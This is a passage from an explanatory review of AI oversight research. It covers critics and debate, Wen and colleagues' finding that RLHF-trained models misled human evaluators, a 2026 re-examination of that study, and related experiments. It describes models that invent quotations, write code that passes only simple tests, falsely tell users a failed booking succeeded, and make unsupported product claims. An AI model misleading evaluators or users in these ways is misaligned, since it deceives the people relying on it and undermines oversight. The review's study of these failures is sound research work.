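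The opponent catches a wrong answer at least once in ρ^d debates on average. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, that is once in 1,024 debates, while checking everything with 99 subclaims at each level would take about 9.5 billion checks. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that uses only people's verdicts, and no information about how they reach them, can do substantially better on the same argument. Long arguments in which every step matters therefore still take a lot of work to check, much as Barnes and Christiano had concluded.

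### Fixed critics and retrained critics

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) points out that debate theory usually assumes models can already solve the problem, and argues that the theory should focus on learning instead. Whether critiques can keep up depends largely on whether the critic keeps learning while the policy does.

A fixed critic keeps missing the same errors, and training can move the policy towards them. The table shows this effect in the four-category example from the previous section. It gives the false-acceptance rate before training, after training with the original penalty (β = 0.2), and after training with half that penalty. The last row assumes that developers have retrained the critic so that it also reveals four fifths of the errors that both it and the evaluator used to miss.

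| | Before training | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 36% | 66% | 70% |
| Fixed critic | 18% | 45% | 67% |
| Critic retrained once | 15% | 26% | 58% |

With the weaker penalty, the fixed critic hardly lowers the false-acceptance rate. It still reduces accepted errors from 8.3% of outputs to 1.6%, because the policy can learn to give correct answers instead. Retraining the critic once delays the rise in the rate but doesn't stop it, so developers would have to keep retraining it.

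How fast a real policy exploits a fixed critic depends on which errors the policy can learn to make. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) finds that policies exploit a checker where it is too lenient about behaviour they can learn. In *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026), a policy exploited fixed critics of varying quality within a few hundred updates on an arithmetic puzzle, though these critics gave scores, not comments. But *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that with a strong fixed checker, the share of newly credited items that did not deserve credit showed no upward trend.

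A fixed critic can also become less useful even if the policy doesn't exploit it. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) argues that as the policy's typical mistakes change, an old critic's comments become redundant or irrelevant. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) therefore alternates between updating the critic and updating the policy.

If the critic can learn to find each new kind of error soon after it appears, the false-acceptance rate need not keep rising with optimization pressure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the critic several times for every policy update, so that it always stays close to the best possible response to the current policy. Errors that no available critic can find, including obfuscated ones, would remain.

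The retrained critic also needs a reliable source of labels. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) uses expert answers, and rewards the critic for telling them apart from the policy's. If the labels instead come from the evaluators the policy is learning to convince, the critic can learn their mistakes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other can end up sharing the same errors, and recommends outside preference data or strong competition between the two.

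A fixed critic should help less and less as the policy becomes more capable, because the policy can produce more of the errors that the critic misses. If developers instead build the critic from the newer model and keep retraining it, the result depends on whether the critic gets better at finding flaws faster than the policy gets better at producing errors that are hard to find. Saunders and colleagues saw critics keep up on summaries, but they had trained their models to imitate human examples. They did not know whether the trend would hold if both the policy and the critic were trained with reinforcement learning.

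## The experiment with human evaluators on question answering and code

Critics are worth using mainly if training on approval produces errors that people miss. The main evidence that it does comes from an experiment that Wen and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. They trained two small language models with RLHF and had 45 people judge outputs from before and after training, which took about 150 hours of work. After the models were trained, the evaluators accepted a much larger share of the wrong outputs, although the models had hardly improved at question answering or code.

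### Unintended and intended sophistry

Wen and colleagues use the term "unintended sophistry" for misleading output that emerges from ordinary training without the developer designing for it. "Unintended" here means unintended by the developer, whether or not the model means to mislead anyone.

Earlier researchers had mostly made models misleading on purpose, to study what might someday happen by accident. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) trained a model to write subtly vulnerable code whenever a trigger appeared in its prompt. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) used rewards designed to be exploitable. The human study in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) used a model explicitly told to deceive people. Wen and colleagues call this intended sophistry and doubt that the findings apply to ordinary training.

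Other models had gone wrong without anyone intending it, but hadn't fooled anyone. One learned to steer a video-game boat in circles to keep hitting the same target, and another earned high automatic scores for summaries that were barely readable. A developer can catch failures like these by reading a few outputs. But if training has made the outputs more likely to fool people, the developer may be fooled too.

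Whether the training in this experiment was ordinary is now in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) that the code truncated the stories. After fixing this, they could not reproduce the result for one of the rewards.

### Two policies and three rewards

QuALITY questions come with four options. Wen and colleagues kept the correct one and the wrong one with the most votes, so random guessing is right half the time. Their policy was Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023. They first trained it to imitate 531 answers with arguments from the experiment in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They then trained it with PPO on 8,525 questions, once with each of two reward models.

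The task-specific reward model learned from 8,525 human verdicts on answers with arguments written by people or GPT-4. These evaluators had no time limit. The general reward model learned from 38,716 ChatbotArena comparisons on all kinds of prompts.

For the programming task, the policy was Deepseek-Coder-7B. It first learned to imitate reference solutions to 2,148 problems, then trained with PPO on 2,165 problems. The reward depended on the two simplest tests in each suite, meaning the two that the most programs from the starting policy passed.

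The researchers checked how well this reward imitated human evaluators. Its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. The correlation between true correctness and the verdicts was lower, at 0.49. So, at least for code, training on this reward optimized the policy for something closer to human approval than to correctness. But the correlations cover correct and incorrect programs together, so they don't directly show that the incorrect programs with a high reward were the ones that fooled people.

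### The evaluators

Wen and colleagues hired 45 readers through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and 20 programmers, mostly students of computer science or electronic engineering. Everyone first judged ten practice outputs. The researchers then dropped readers who were very inaccurate, especially those who always accepted the policy's arguments. They also dropped programmers who were careless or whose verdicts seemed to have been generated by ChatGPT. That left 35 readers, all native English speakers, and 10 programmers with experience in Python.

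A passage takes perhaps 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. Readers had three minutes, so they had to search it for the relevant part or rely on the policy's argument. Programmers had ten minutes, and the interface blocked copying so that they could not paste the code into a chatbot.

Evaluators rated their confidence that the output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. A rating above 50% counted as accepting the output, so 50% ("unsure") counted as a rejection. Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 otherwise. Programmers earned $9 for a correct verdict with full confidence, $4 for a correct one with 75% confidence, $2 for "unsure" or for a wrong verdict with 75% confidence, and $1 for a wrong verdict with full confidence.

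The programmers' payment scheme deliberately discourages "unsure", but it also rewards overconfidence. A programmer who thinks their verdict has a 60% chance of being right earns $5.80 on average by claiming certainty and only $3.20 by claiming 75%. The researchers warn against reading the confidence ratings as probabilities. The choice between accepting and rejecting should be less affected, because the scheme pays the same for both.

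Nobody judged the same question twice, and nobody knew which policy had produced an output.

### How the questions were chosen

Each set of results is based on 250 questions. Wen and colleagues drew 200 of them from questions that both policies had answered correctly or both had answered wrongly, balancing the two groups. The other 50 came from questions that only one policy had answered correctly. This mix doesn't match the whole dataset, so they weighted the verdicts to correct for the sampling when they computed correctness, approval and the evaluators' error rate.

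The false-acceptance rate uses only questions that both policies got wrong, about 100 in each setting if the balance was even. For the reading questions, this controls for the answer as well as the difficulty, because there are only two options and both policies must have chosen the same wrong one. Only their arguments differ. The code setting lacks this added control, since two wrong programs for the same problem can contain quite different errors.

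### What changed after training

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | up 6.0 points | up 9.4 points | up 14.3 points |
| Verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False-acceptance rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Evaluators who made more mistakes after training | 71% | 76% | 90% |

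The model's correctness barely changed, falling by 1.8 points with the general reward. The readers judged poorly even before the model was trained, given that random guessing would have made 50% of verdicts wrong. After training with the task-specific reward, more than half of their verdicts were wrong.

We can also use these figures to calculate the change in the share of accepted errors, which the false-acceptance rate alone doesn't give. Approval is accepted errors plus accepted correct outputs, and the evaluators' mistakes are accepted errors plus rejected correct outputs. Adding the two and subtracting correctness leaves twice the accepted errors. With the general reward, accepted errors therefore rose by (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2 = 9.3 points, which is almost all of the gain in approval. If correctness stayed the same in the other two settings, accepted errors rose by about 14 points for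 programs and about 11 for questions with the task-specific reward.

This resembles the case in the theory where the questions are too hard for the policy to learn. It also fits Lang and colleagues' definition of deceptive inflation, because the trained policy looked better to evaluators than the starting policy did, and they overestimated it more. Lang and colleagues call the experiment the work most closely related to theirs.

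Wen and colleagues checked whether a few easily fooled people might have produced the result. They compared each evaluator's error rates on the trained and starting policies' outputs, and tested whether the average difference could be zero. The p-values were 0.003 for both sets of questions and 0.049 for programs, where nine of the ten programmers did worse on the trained policy's outputs. The last value is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05, which isn't surprising with so few people. The tests count all the evaluators' mistakes, including rejecting correct outputs. They don't measure how much the results would vary if the policies were trained again.

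The starting policy for question answering was the same for both rewards, but its false-acceptance rate was 41.0% in one comparison and 46.7% in the other, which used a different set of questions. This 5.7-point gap gives a rough hint of the noise in the rates. The increases of about 24 points are much larger.

Evaluators didn't put less effort into checking the trained policy's output, either. Readers used the full three minutes for both policies. Programmers spent 558 seconds on programs from the trained policy and 540 on programs from the other, and they wrote slightly more tests, and more varied ones, for the trained policy's programs. The limit was 600 seconds, though, so they had little time left for extra effort.

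Readers also labelled more wrong answers as correct with full confidence, while programmers mostly did so with 75% confidence. The researchers suspect that the programmers knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs.

### A misleading argument

One reading question is about how the Martians in a story differ from humans from Earth. The right answer is that the Martians value material possessions more, but both policies chose the other option, that the Martians are much dirtier.

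The starting policy supported this answer with lines about the Martians' guttural speech and their lack of interest in recreation, and even remarked that their speech was just a physical difference. An evaluator rejected the argument because nothing in it supported the answer. The trained policy quoted someone who is late for a bath and worries about being smelly, then a description of a completely disordered apartment. It concluded that Martians value cleanliness less than people from Earth do. The evaluator accepted the answer and called the evidence convincing.

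Wen and colleagues classify the quotations as fabricated. The argument would be poor even if they were real, because the trained policy attributes the remark about the bath to one of the visitors from Earth, who is talking about his own group. A reader could have rejected the argument within three minutes by looking for either quotation in the passage or by noticing who was speaking, but only if they thought to check.

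Both policies invented evidence, but only the trained policy's inventions were relevant to its answer. The trained policy also contradicted itself less. In another example, the starting policy's argument switched from supporting one answer to supporting the other, and the evaluator couldn't tell which answer it was meant to support.

Some of the trained policy's arguments contained subtler mistakes. One argument was that hybrid journals, which publish some free articles and some behind a paywall, practise "green" open access because authors can pay to make an article free. But green open access means authors deposit copies in an archive. The evaluator accepted the argument with 75% confidence, but noted that they would need definitions of the terms to be sure.

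### A program that passed the evaluator's tests

The clearest programming example is a problem about a text editor. The input is the length of a text followed by the text, in which underscores and brackets separate the words. The program must print the length of the longest word outside brackets and the number of words inside them.

The starting policy's program treats the first line of the input as the text, but that line contains only the length. It failed the evaluator's first test and every test in the full suite. The trained policy's program reads the input correctly and goes through the text one character at a time. It passed all four tests the evaluator wrote, and the evaluator was 100% confident that it was correct. But it passed only 26.8% of the full suite.

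The code shows why. It counts a word as "inside" whenever it reaches a bracket right after a word, whether that bracket is opening or closing. It also ignores a word at the very end of the text when it looks for the longest one. Here is what it does with four short inputs:

| Text | Right answer | The program's answer |
|---|---|---|
| `hello_(a)` | 5 and 1 | 5 and 1 |
| `hello_(a_b)` | 5 and 2 | 5 and 1 |
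| `hello(a)` | 5 and 1 | 0 and 2 |
| `(a)_hello` | 5 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

The failing inputs are all ordinary. Putting two words inside one pair of brackets is enough to make the program fail, and if a critic had suggested that test, the evaluator would have found the error in seconds.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the policy may have learned to predict and exploit the tests that people write, though it never saw those tests in training. A simpler possible explanation is that programs that work only on simple inputs do well in both training and human evaluation. The reward came from each problem's two simplest tests, and people who are short of time also write simple tests.

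The trained policy sometimes wrote a less correct program than the starting policy. On a problem about rearranging an array, its program passed 26.8% of the test suite, while the starting policy's passed 58.3%. Evaluators found the error in the starting policy's program more easily because it was in a short, separate function. The trained policy's program was one long piece of code with nested loops and conditions, so evaluators relied on testing it, and it passed all the tests they used.

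The researchers measured this difference in readability in two ways. Wrong programs from the trained policy contained fewer helper functions, which are small named pieces of code that each do one job. They also had higher cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of independent paths through a program. The reward depended only on two tests, so it neither rewarded nor penalised unreadable code, but a policy that adds special cases until easy inputs work tends to produce tangled code.

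Evaluators also lost some of the cues they used to reject programs quickly. Many began by looking for code that would crash on unusual inputs. In a problem about a cinema clerk giving change, they rejected the starting policy's program because it appeared to read outside a list. Python doesn't crash there, because a negative position counts back from the end of the list. The evaluators were partly lucky, because the program was wrong for a different reason. It accepts a queue paying with bills of 25, 25 and 100, though the clerk needs 75 in change and has only 50. The trained policy's program was also wrong, but it didn't contain the suspicious line and it passed five tests.

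### Training on correctness instead

To see whether the imperfect rewards were responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained policies on true correctness. The question-answering policy earned a reward only for the right answer, and the programming policy only for passing the full test suite. People judged the outputs for 160 of the 250 questions in each dataset.

Correctness rose this time, so the training procedure could improve a policy when the reward was right. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false-acceptance rate increased much less than under the imperfect rewards. For programs, the evaluators' confidence also matched the truth better.

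The comparison is cleaner for programs than for questions, because both rewards for programs come from tests and differ mainly in how thorough those tests are. For questions, the reward for correctness ignores the argument, while both reward models score it. The policy trained on correctness was therefore not rewarded for arguing well, and its explanations were so unconvincing that readers often chose "unsure", which counts as a rejection. That would lower the false-acceptance rate even if a truthful reward did nothing to discourage misleading arguments. A better control would have rewarded the policy for arguing well, but only when its answer was right.

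### A probe that finds planted flaws

Errors that evaluators miss might still be detectable from the model's internal state. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found this for the sleeper agents in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). They compared the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, for a conversation in which an assistant says it is a helpful AI and one in which it says it isn't. The difference gives a direction, and the probe scores each new output by how far its activations lie along that direction. The probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%, which means that it ranks a randomly chosen flawed program as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one 99.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

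Wen and colleagues strengthened the method by training a small neural network on the activations. Even the best result from a search over many settings was little better than guessing on their own trained policy. They conclude that unintended sophistry can be inherently different from planted sophistry, and that developers shouldn't assume a detector for one will catch the other.

That warning is sound, but the result doesn't show whether the trained policy internally represented the faults in its programs. Hubinger and colleagues built the sleeper agent to behave differently when it sees its trigger, so a probe can succeed by detecting the change in behaviour without recognising the flaw in the code. The policy in this experiment has no trigger. If it writes a faulty program without internally representing the fault, the probe has nothing to detect. A critic could still find the fault by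 examining the program and trying it on new inputs.

### Better at hiding errors, or just better at writing?

The results might have a less dramatic explanation than the one in the paper's title, that models "learn to mislead". A 7-billion-parameter model that has imitated only 531 examples argues clumsily, contradicting itself and quoting irrelevant lines. Almost any training that made it more coherent would make evaluators more likely to accept its wrong answers, even if the training didn't favour errors in particular.

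This makes no difference to someone relying on the evaluators' verdicts, since the evaluators approve the wrong answers either way. But if the rate rose because the policy stopped contradicting itself, that gain can happen only once, and a developer who starts from a model that already writes well should see a much smaller rise. If the policy has instead learned which errors evaluators overlook, further training could keep raising the rate.

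Better writing should also lead evaluators to accept more correct outputs. By a rough estimate from the overall figures, the share of all outputs that were both correct and accepted rose by just 0.1 points with the general reward. It hardly changed for programs and fell by about 5 points with the task-specific reward, again assuming that correctness stayed the same. This share had plenty of room to rise, since evaluators seem to have rejected a third or more of the correct outputs before training. The approval gains therefore went almost entirely to wrong outputs, which is hard to explain by better writing alone.

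This is stronger evidence for programs than for arguments. The programs became less readable, contrary to the simpler account, and it is easy to see how the reward favoured errors that simple tests miss. For reading questions, the examples suggest that coherence explains much of the effect. The calculation is also approximate, because it combines several estimates that each have sampling error. A direct test would be to have someone tidy up the starting policy's wrong arguments without adding evidence, and see how many more of them evaluators accept.

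A program is either right or wrong under the gold label, so one that fails a single test counts the same as one that fails every test. If the trained policy's wrong programs were on average closer to working than those from before training, evaluators would have had some reason to accept more of them. Wen and colleagues give the share of tests passed only for individual examples, and the trained policy's program passes more tests in some of these and fewer in others.

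### Evaluators without AI assistance

The evaluators worked alone, and the researchers tried to ensure this by blocking copying and dropping people who appeared to use ChatGPT. The experiment therefore measures how an unassisted evaluator's false-acceptance rate changes with training. It doesn't measure how much lower the rate would have been with a critic, before or after training.

A tool that checks quotations against the passage would have exposed the invented evidence about the Martians, and running the text editor program on one well-chosen input would have exposed its error. But the researchers selected these examples because the errors are easy to explain to a reader, so they may not be typical of the errors that evaluators missed. Wen and colleagues note that most research on AI assistance hadn't tested it on subtle, misleading errors, with Saunders and colleagues as an exception.

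These outputs would also be an easier test for a critic than outputs from a policy trained with a reward that imitated evaluators who saw critiques. Such a policy might stop inventing quotations and learn to cherry-pick real ones instead. It might also learn to answer more questions correctly, because inventing quotations would no longer be an easy way to gain approval. The four-category example allows for both outcomes, and this experiment doesn't indicate which effect would be larger.

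We also can't tell whether the false-acceptance rate was still climbing or had levelled off, because the researchers measured each policy only at the start and end of training. They used one model size for each task and did not vary the evaluators' skill or time, so the experiment can't show how the rate changes with any of these.

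## The 2026 re-examination of that experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll originally wanted to extend the experiment by replacing Wen and colleagues' human feedback with AI feedback. They began by rerunning the published code for the reading questions with the general reward. As in the original paper, the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. But in several runs, the trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of the questions.

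A policy that bases its answers on the story should not favour one letter. RLHF hadn't created the preference for B, because the starting checkpoint that came with the code already chose B for 88.5% of the questions. The original team hadn't known about this. Chandna and colleagues went through the code to find the cause. They posted their findings on the forum LessWrong in December 2025 and published a revised version in the blog track of the ICLR conference in 2026.

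### Neither model could read the story

During training, the code cut off each passage after 482 tokens, so the policy typically saw only the first tenth of the story. Some cutting was unavoidable because Llama-2-7B can take in only 4,096 tokens, but it had room for about eight times as much text.

To estimate how many questions the policy could still answer, Chandna and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the full and shortened versions of each passage, with the question and both options. GPT-4o judged the shortened version insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. It chose the right answer from the full passage for 95% and 92% of them, respectively, so it could do the task well. The shares judged insufficient may still be too high, because the prompt asked whether the shortened passage settled the answer "unambiguously", and a passage can make one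 option more likely without settling the answer.

Both reward models received even less information when they scored answers during PPO. They were given the question, the two options, and the policy's answer and argument, but none of the story. The task-specific reward model had also been trained on human verdicts without the stories, so it could not learn to compare an argument with the text.

So for most questions the policy couldn't reliably produce the right answer, and the reward model couldn't reliably identify it. The policy also couldn't decline to answer, because the task required it to choose an option and defend it. Training could therefore improve little except how convincing the arguments sounded. An alternative explanation for the result on reading questions is that the policy may have learned to persuade because it couldn't learn to answer correctly. This resembles the toy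 case in which correct answers are unreachable, except that a guess between two options is right half the time.

The missing text may also explain the invented quotations. The starting policy was trained to argue by imitating people who had the story and could quote it. If this imitation stage also used shortened passages, it taught the policy to produce quotations from text it wasn't given. The published code leaves this stage out, so outsiders can't check whether the passages were shortened.

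### The rerun with full stories

Chandna and colleagues fixed the set-up for the general reward and trained a policy again. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, so they replaced Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B, which has a longer context window of 128,000 tokens. They also rewrote the reward model's prompt and asked the policy to reason before answering, whereas the original had asked for the answer first.

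In the re-examination, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%. The new policy also split its answers fairly evenly between the two letters.

It is less clear how much of this gain came from better reading. Chandna and colleagues also describe a training curve that rises from 36% to 70%. The starting value is well below chance, which suggests that some responses contained no usable answer. They report that some responses early in training hit the length limit before reaching an answer. The 49% is no better than guessing, although this policy had the full story. They attribute this mostly to limited imitation training. RLHF may therefore have partly taught the policy to finish its answers and brought out a reading ability that Llama 3.1 already had. The gain would still be useful to a developer, and the original experiment found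 none with this reward.

Nobody showed the new policy's answers to people, so we don't know whether the false-acceptance rate rose in the rerun. Chandna and colleagues argue that a policy generally has to exploit the reward model before it can exploit people. But the false-acceptance rate can rise while a policy improves greatly, as in the four-category example. Even if the rate had risen as it did in the original, from 46.7% to 70.2%, accepted errors would have fallen from about 24% of all outputs to about 20%, because far fewer answers were wrong. Evaluators would have had to accept more than 85% of the remaining wrong answers for accepted errors to increase.

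### Putting the truncation back

The rerun changed several things at once, so Chandna and colleagues ran an ablation, a test that undoes one change and keeps the rest. They kept Llama 3.1 and the new prompts, but shortened the policy's stories again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance. The two runs differed mainly in access to the story, so most of the gain to 72% must have depended on that access. This is the re-examination's cleanest finding, although it seems to rest on a single run of each kind.

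The ablation is less informative about misleading arguments. Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as a rise in the training reward together with a fall in true accuracy. By this definition, the hacking didn't return when they restored the truncation. This is hard to reconcile with their summary, which attributes the hacking entirely to the missing context. If that were the only cause, removing the context again should have brought the hacking back, so the new model, the new prompts or chance must have played a part.

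Their definition also depends on the original experiment's very small fall in accuracy, which could easily be noise in a policy that is mostly guessing. Wen and colleagues were worried that approval rose *without* a gain in correctness. The ablation may have reproduced part of that pattern, because Chandna and colleagues indicate that the training reward increased in their runs, and accuracy in this one barely moved. Its arguments may also have become more convincing to people, but we can't tell without human verdicts.

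At least four differences between the original and the repaired set-up remain confounded:

- The policy is a newer and more capable model.
- It reasons before it answers, so its argument can influence its choice.
- The new prompts describe a checker that marks each quotation as matching the story or not, and they tell the reward model to distrust quotations that don't match. If it worked as described, inventing evidence would have become much less profitable.
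- The new model needed different training settings, including a different KL penalty and learning rate.

The third difference is especially relevant here because a quotation checker is a simple form of assistance for the evaluator. Its effect might be large, but the rerun can't separate it from those of the other changes. Chandna and colleagues had a small academic budget and could do only one run at a time, each taking about three days on eight A100 processors.

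### The programming experiment

The code for the programming task allowed 384 tokens for the problem description and another 384 for the program. Chandna and colleagues put the share of descriptions that were too long at about 35% in their summary but roughly 30% in their analysis. For the analysis, they added a marker to the end of each description and checked whether it remained after truncation.

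They suggest two ways these limits could have made the programs harder to judge. The policy may have learned to write denser code to stay under the output limit, or to add branches for cases that the missing part of the description might have mentioned. Both would fit the tangled programs that Wen and colleagues found. A tight limit could also discourage helper functions, because they take up tokens.

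Chandna and colleagues didn't test either idea, because they didn't repeat the training run for programs. They only confirmed that the supplied starting checkpoint solves about 35% of the problems, about the same share as the paper's starting policy. In the forum version of their post, they say they would be "somewhat surprised" if the limits explained most of the effect on programs.

That seems right. About two thirds of the descriptions were complete, so the policy could often work out what a correct program should do. Also, the reward came from running the program, which gives at least some information about correctness. The reward model for the reading questions had no comparable way to check an answer against the story.

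### How the control arm could improve

The control arm, in which Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness, further supports the programming result. The false-acceptance rate rose much less in this arm than in the main experiment. If both ran with the same token limits, they differed mainly in the reward, so the limits alone can't have caused the original increase, though they might have made it larger.

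The control arm is harder to explain for reading questions. If 86.4% of the questions were unanswerable and the policy guessed on them and was right half the time, its accuracy could reach at most 13.6% + 43.2% = 56.8%. It started at about 52%, so it could gain only about 5 points. Wen and colleagues report in words that correctness increased, which is consistent with a gain of that size.

A larger gain would need another explanation. The answer options may contain clues, for example if right answers tend to be worded differently from wrong ones, and a reward based on gold labels would teach the policy to use them. GPT-4o, applying a strict standard, may also have marked questions as unanswerable when the opening of the story gave a useful hint. Another possibility is that this arm used longer passages. Running it again with the published code would help decide between these explanations,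 but Chandna and colleagues don't report doing so.

The gain is still evidence that the training algorithm worked. This is useful because a commenter on the forum post had asked a language model to search the code for bugs, and it flagged possible faults in the PPO implementation that the commenter hadn't checked. But the control arm doesn't answer the criticism about missing context, because a gold label contains exactly the information that the reward models lacked. To answer it, Wen and colleagues would need a reward model that imitates people and is also given the story.

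### Disclosure and the original team's reply

Chandna and colleagues say that Wen and colleagues' paper mentions neither the truncation nor the fact that the reward model wasn't given the story. They appear to be right about the truncation. But an appendix to the paper, read literally, does disclose that the reward model lacked the story. It lists the inputs for each stage of training, and the entry for the task-specific reward model includes the question, the options, the answer and the argument, but no passage.

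Few readers would have taken it literally, though. The same table lists only the question and options as the policy's input, although the code also gave the policy the beginning of the story. The table looks like shorthand that omits the passage everywhere. The main text says that each question comes with a long passage and that the human evaluators received it. A careful reader of the appendix might have suspected a problem with the reward model, but could not have learned there that the policy's stories were cut to a tenth of their length.

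The original team wrote a reply, which Chandna and colleagues included in the forum version but only summarised in the ICLR version. The team's first argument is about intention. They describe the trained policy as a model organism, meaning a model in which researchers create a problem to study it, and say that flawed rewards were part of the design. They didn't prompt the policy to deceive people, give it deceptive examples to imitate, or explicitly reward deception. In their view, an exploitable reward doesn't make the resulting behaviour intentional, since every reward model trained on human preferences has such flaws.

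This is a fairly convincing defence of the word "unintended". But Wen and colleagues also presented their training as typical, writing that they had used "a standard RLHF pipeline". The reader who commented on the forum post objected that the paper had not been presented as a model-organism study, and that other researchers cite it as an example of misbehaviour arising naturally.

The second argument is that the set-up was realistic. Truncation is common in popular training software such as trlx, which the experiment used. The team concede that the leading AI companies may be able to afford training on long texts, but say many other companies can't. They also say that withholding the story from the reward model simulates people who have too little time to check a long article, and that earlier debate experiments limited their evaluators in similar ways.

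The comparison with hurried people doesn't fit the rest of the experiment very well, partly because the reward model lacked aids that the people had. The hurried evaluators in the human study could search the passage for a quotation. The people whose verdicts trained the task-specific reward model weren't hurried. They had taken part in the experiments for *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), where they couldn't read the whole story. But as Chandna and colleagues point out, they had a tool that verified quotations, and some also heard an opposing debater.

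The argument about truncation is stronger. A chatbot may well see only part of a long document and be asked about the rest, and its evaluators may not have the document at all. The original team did not notice that a policy gave the same letter almost every time, so even a fault that makes seven out of eight training questions unanswerable can clearly survive in a real project. The experiment is then evidence about training in which important information is missing, a narrower subject than RLHF in general.

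The original team doesn't seem to have continued the discussion on the forum, where Wen's comments deal with other research.

### Which claims survive

The re-examination affects the claims of the original paper to very different degrees.

| Original claim | After the re-examination |
|---|---|
| The reading experiments used a standard pipeline | Falls: neither the policy nor the reward model had the information that the task required |
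| Training with the general reward doesn't improve reading accuracy | Falls as a general claim: a policy with full stories reached 72%, though other changes contributed |
| Training with the task-specific reward doesn't improve reading accuracy | Weakened: the same information was missing, but nobody has rerun this arm |
| Evaluators accept about 24 points more of the wrong answers to reading questions | Stands as a measurement of these policies, but is a poor guide to policies that can read the source |
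| Evaluators accept about 18 points more of the wrong programs | Slightly weakened: the token limits may have contributed |
| A probe for planted flaws fails on the trained programming policy | Untouched |

The human verdicts remain valid because the faults were in the training, not in the evaluation. The code review changes only what we should expect from other models. A policy that can learn the right answers would probably show an increase smaller than 24 points. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is in ordinary training.

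The experiment's conclusion now depends mainly on the programming result, which is statistically the less certain of the two because so few programmers took part. A repeat with more evaluators and longer token limits would therefore be valuable. Later papers such as *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) cite the original experiment, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of its human study, with or without its faults corrected.

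## Other training experiments: user feedback, persuasion and checkable answers

In the disputed reading experiment, the policy usually lacked the text it needed, so it had little chance of learning to answer correctly. Other researchers have studied training on approval in settings without this problem. Their results suggest that such training can make false but pleasing statements more common, but give much less evidence about how often a person trying to catch errors would accept those statements.

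### A shopping assistant with the facts in its prompt

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied an assistant in a simulated shop. The user wants a product with a certain feature, such as 5G, but can see only the prices of three products. The assistant has a table of their features. The researchers created 3,600 scenarios in which they controlled the table's entry for the cheapest product, and a language model classified what the assistant claimed about that product. The table below compares Llama-3-8B before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction.

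| Entry for the cheapest product | Assistant claims it has the feature, before RLHF | Assistant claims it has the feature, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

With the three cases equally common, the share of positive claims that the table supported fell from 73% to 39%. The policy had the right answer in its prompt, so missing information can't explain the drop. When the product lacked the feature, the share of replies stating that it was missing fell from 61.9% to 25.8%.

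Liang and colleagues also asked the model multiple-choice questions and treated the probability it gave to a statement being true as its internal belief. Their "Bullshit Index" is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between this belief and the model's claim. It is 0 if claims always match beliefs (or always contradict them) and 1 if the two are unrelated. RLHF raised it by 0.285. They conclude that RLHF mainly made the model less committed to reporting the facts, rather than confused about them. If so, the same model might still point out a false claim when used as a critic. But this is an easy case for a critic, because the fact is in the prompt.

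RLHF also increased paltering, which means misleading people with literally true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. In a regression on how well buyers' decisions turned out, paltering had the most negative coefficient after training (−0.89, compared with −0.49 before). This evidence is weaker than the figures in the table because a language model did the labelling, and people who were asked to label such statements agreed with one another only slightly more often than they would by chance. Four kinds of misleading language became 27% to 58% more frequent in the shop, but only about 4% to 10% more frequent on two other sets of prompts.

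### Simulated users who give a thumbs-up

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) includes a setting in which a user asks a chatbot to book a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. The researchers trained the chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. These simulated users tended to give a bad rating when the chatbot mentioned the error. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to discourage the user from taking the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

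This closely resembles Lang and colleagues' example of an agent that hides a failed installation. It also shows a limit of critique assistance. A critic that reads only the conversation has no more evidence of a failed booking or a missing product feature than the user does. To expose the lie, the critic needs the tool's error message or the product table.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings, and similar training also produced it in Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters. But Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward this behaviour. Their experiment is evidence about what a model learns if users give such feedback. It didn't measure how many real users would give it.

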